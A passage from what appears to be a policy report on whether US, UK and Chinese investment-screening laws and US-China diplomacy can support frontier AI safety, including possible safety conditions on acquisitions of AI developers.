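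Clear government authority probably helps more than shared ownership. A safety agreement needs someone who can order a developer to stop, and few shareholders could do that against their government's wishes. But authority helps only if the two governments want an agreement. In the race model, separating the teams would do no harm if hostility stayed the same, but a rise in hostility could outweigh the benefit of having only two parties.

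Investment vetoes have contributed little to the current division between leading American and Chinese AI developers. These companies were built under separate owners, and Manus did not train a frontier model. Export controls and travel limits probably do more to keep the two countries' AI staff and technology apart.

The US and Chinese governments have taken a small step towards cooperation. Around the time of a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei welcomes the effort in his November essay. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not limit what either country trains or let either inspect the other's data centres.

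Fortune (2026) reports that some experts want a deal like those on nuclear arms, with limits on both sides and a way to verify them. Belfield would let countries import advanced chips only if they accepted international safety checks, which would give China something to gain by complying. Amodei also wants talks with China but would keep export controls in place. This would preserve the American lead if talks fail, but it relies more than Belfield's plan on a shared fear of accidents.

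The time the United States could spend on safety depends partly on the size of its lead. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that British and American government testers compared Moonshot's Kimi K3 with leading American models in July 2026. In a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the American models reached 28.5. The gap suggests some room for caution, but the test covered only one kind of task. Moonshot also planned to publish the model's weights, which no government can recall once people have copied them.

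### Whether screening laws cover AI safety

None of the three screening laws makes AI safety a separate ground for intervention. Reviewers must find a risk to national security, which could probably include some safety failures, such as a model that helps criminals attack power stations or design biological weapons. General worries about a company's culture or speed would be harder to include.

The risk must also come from the deal. CFIUS could object if a foreign buyer planned to remove safeguards from an American developer's models or abolish the team that tests them. It could not use the sale to correct existing bad practices that the buyer would leave unchanged. The NSI Act reaches further because it also covers domestic buyers, but ministers would still have to link the acquisition to a security risk. Chinese officials have more freedom in practice, since they can prohibit a deal without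 publishing their reasons.

A new AI safety law might reduce CFIUS's role, because the president can prohibit a deal only if no other law deals adequately with the danger. The US has no general federal law on frontier AI safety at present. If Congress passed one along the lines Amodei suggests, a buyer could argue that the law already regulated the developer sufficiently.

### What a safety condition could contain

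If reviewers did find a security risk, they could clear the deal on terms that protected the developer's safety work. Such terms could require the new owner to:

- preserve the safety team's power to delay a release;
- reserve a minimum share of computing power for safety research;
- give independent evaluators continued access to models and training records;
- report serious incidents to the government within a fixed number of days;
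- keep any safety commitments that the developer had already made to governments or other companies.

The authority to delay releases and the share of computing power matter most, because a new owner could weaken both without dismissing anyone. Officials would need to define the terms precisely. Otherwise, "safety research" might come to include ordinary product testing, and a company could meet its quota without doing more to prevent serious harm.

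Enforcement would be difficult because CFIUS has far more agreements to monitor than it checks with site visits in a year. It could appoint an organisation such as METR to monitor an AI developer, since METR's staff already do similar work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The Trump administration also prefers conditions that companies can finish, but safety work has to continue for as long as a developer trains new models. A condition with a fixed term, like SoftBank's promise at Arm, might expire just as the models became more dangerous.

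Such conditions would bind only developers that foreign investors buy or invest in. If officials imposed a slower pace on one of them, its American-owned rivals could overtake it, and other developers would have a reason to refuse foreign money. Officials could avoid this by requiring the buyer to honour a limit that already applied to every developer, but no such limit currently exists.
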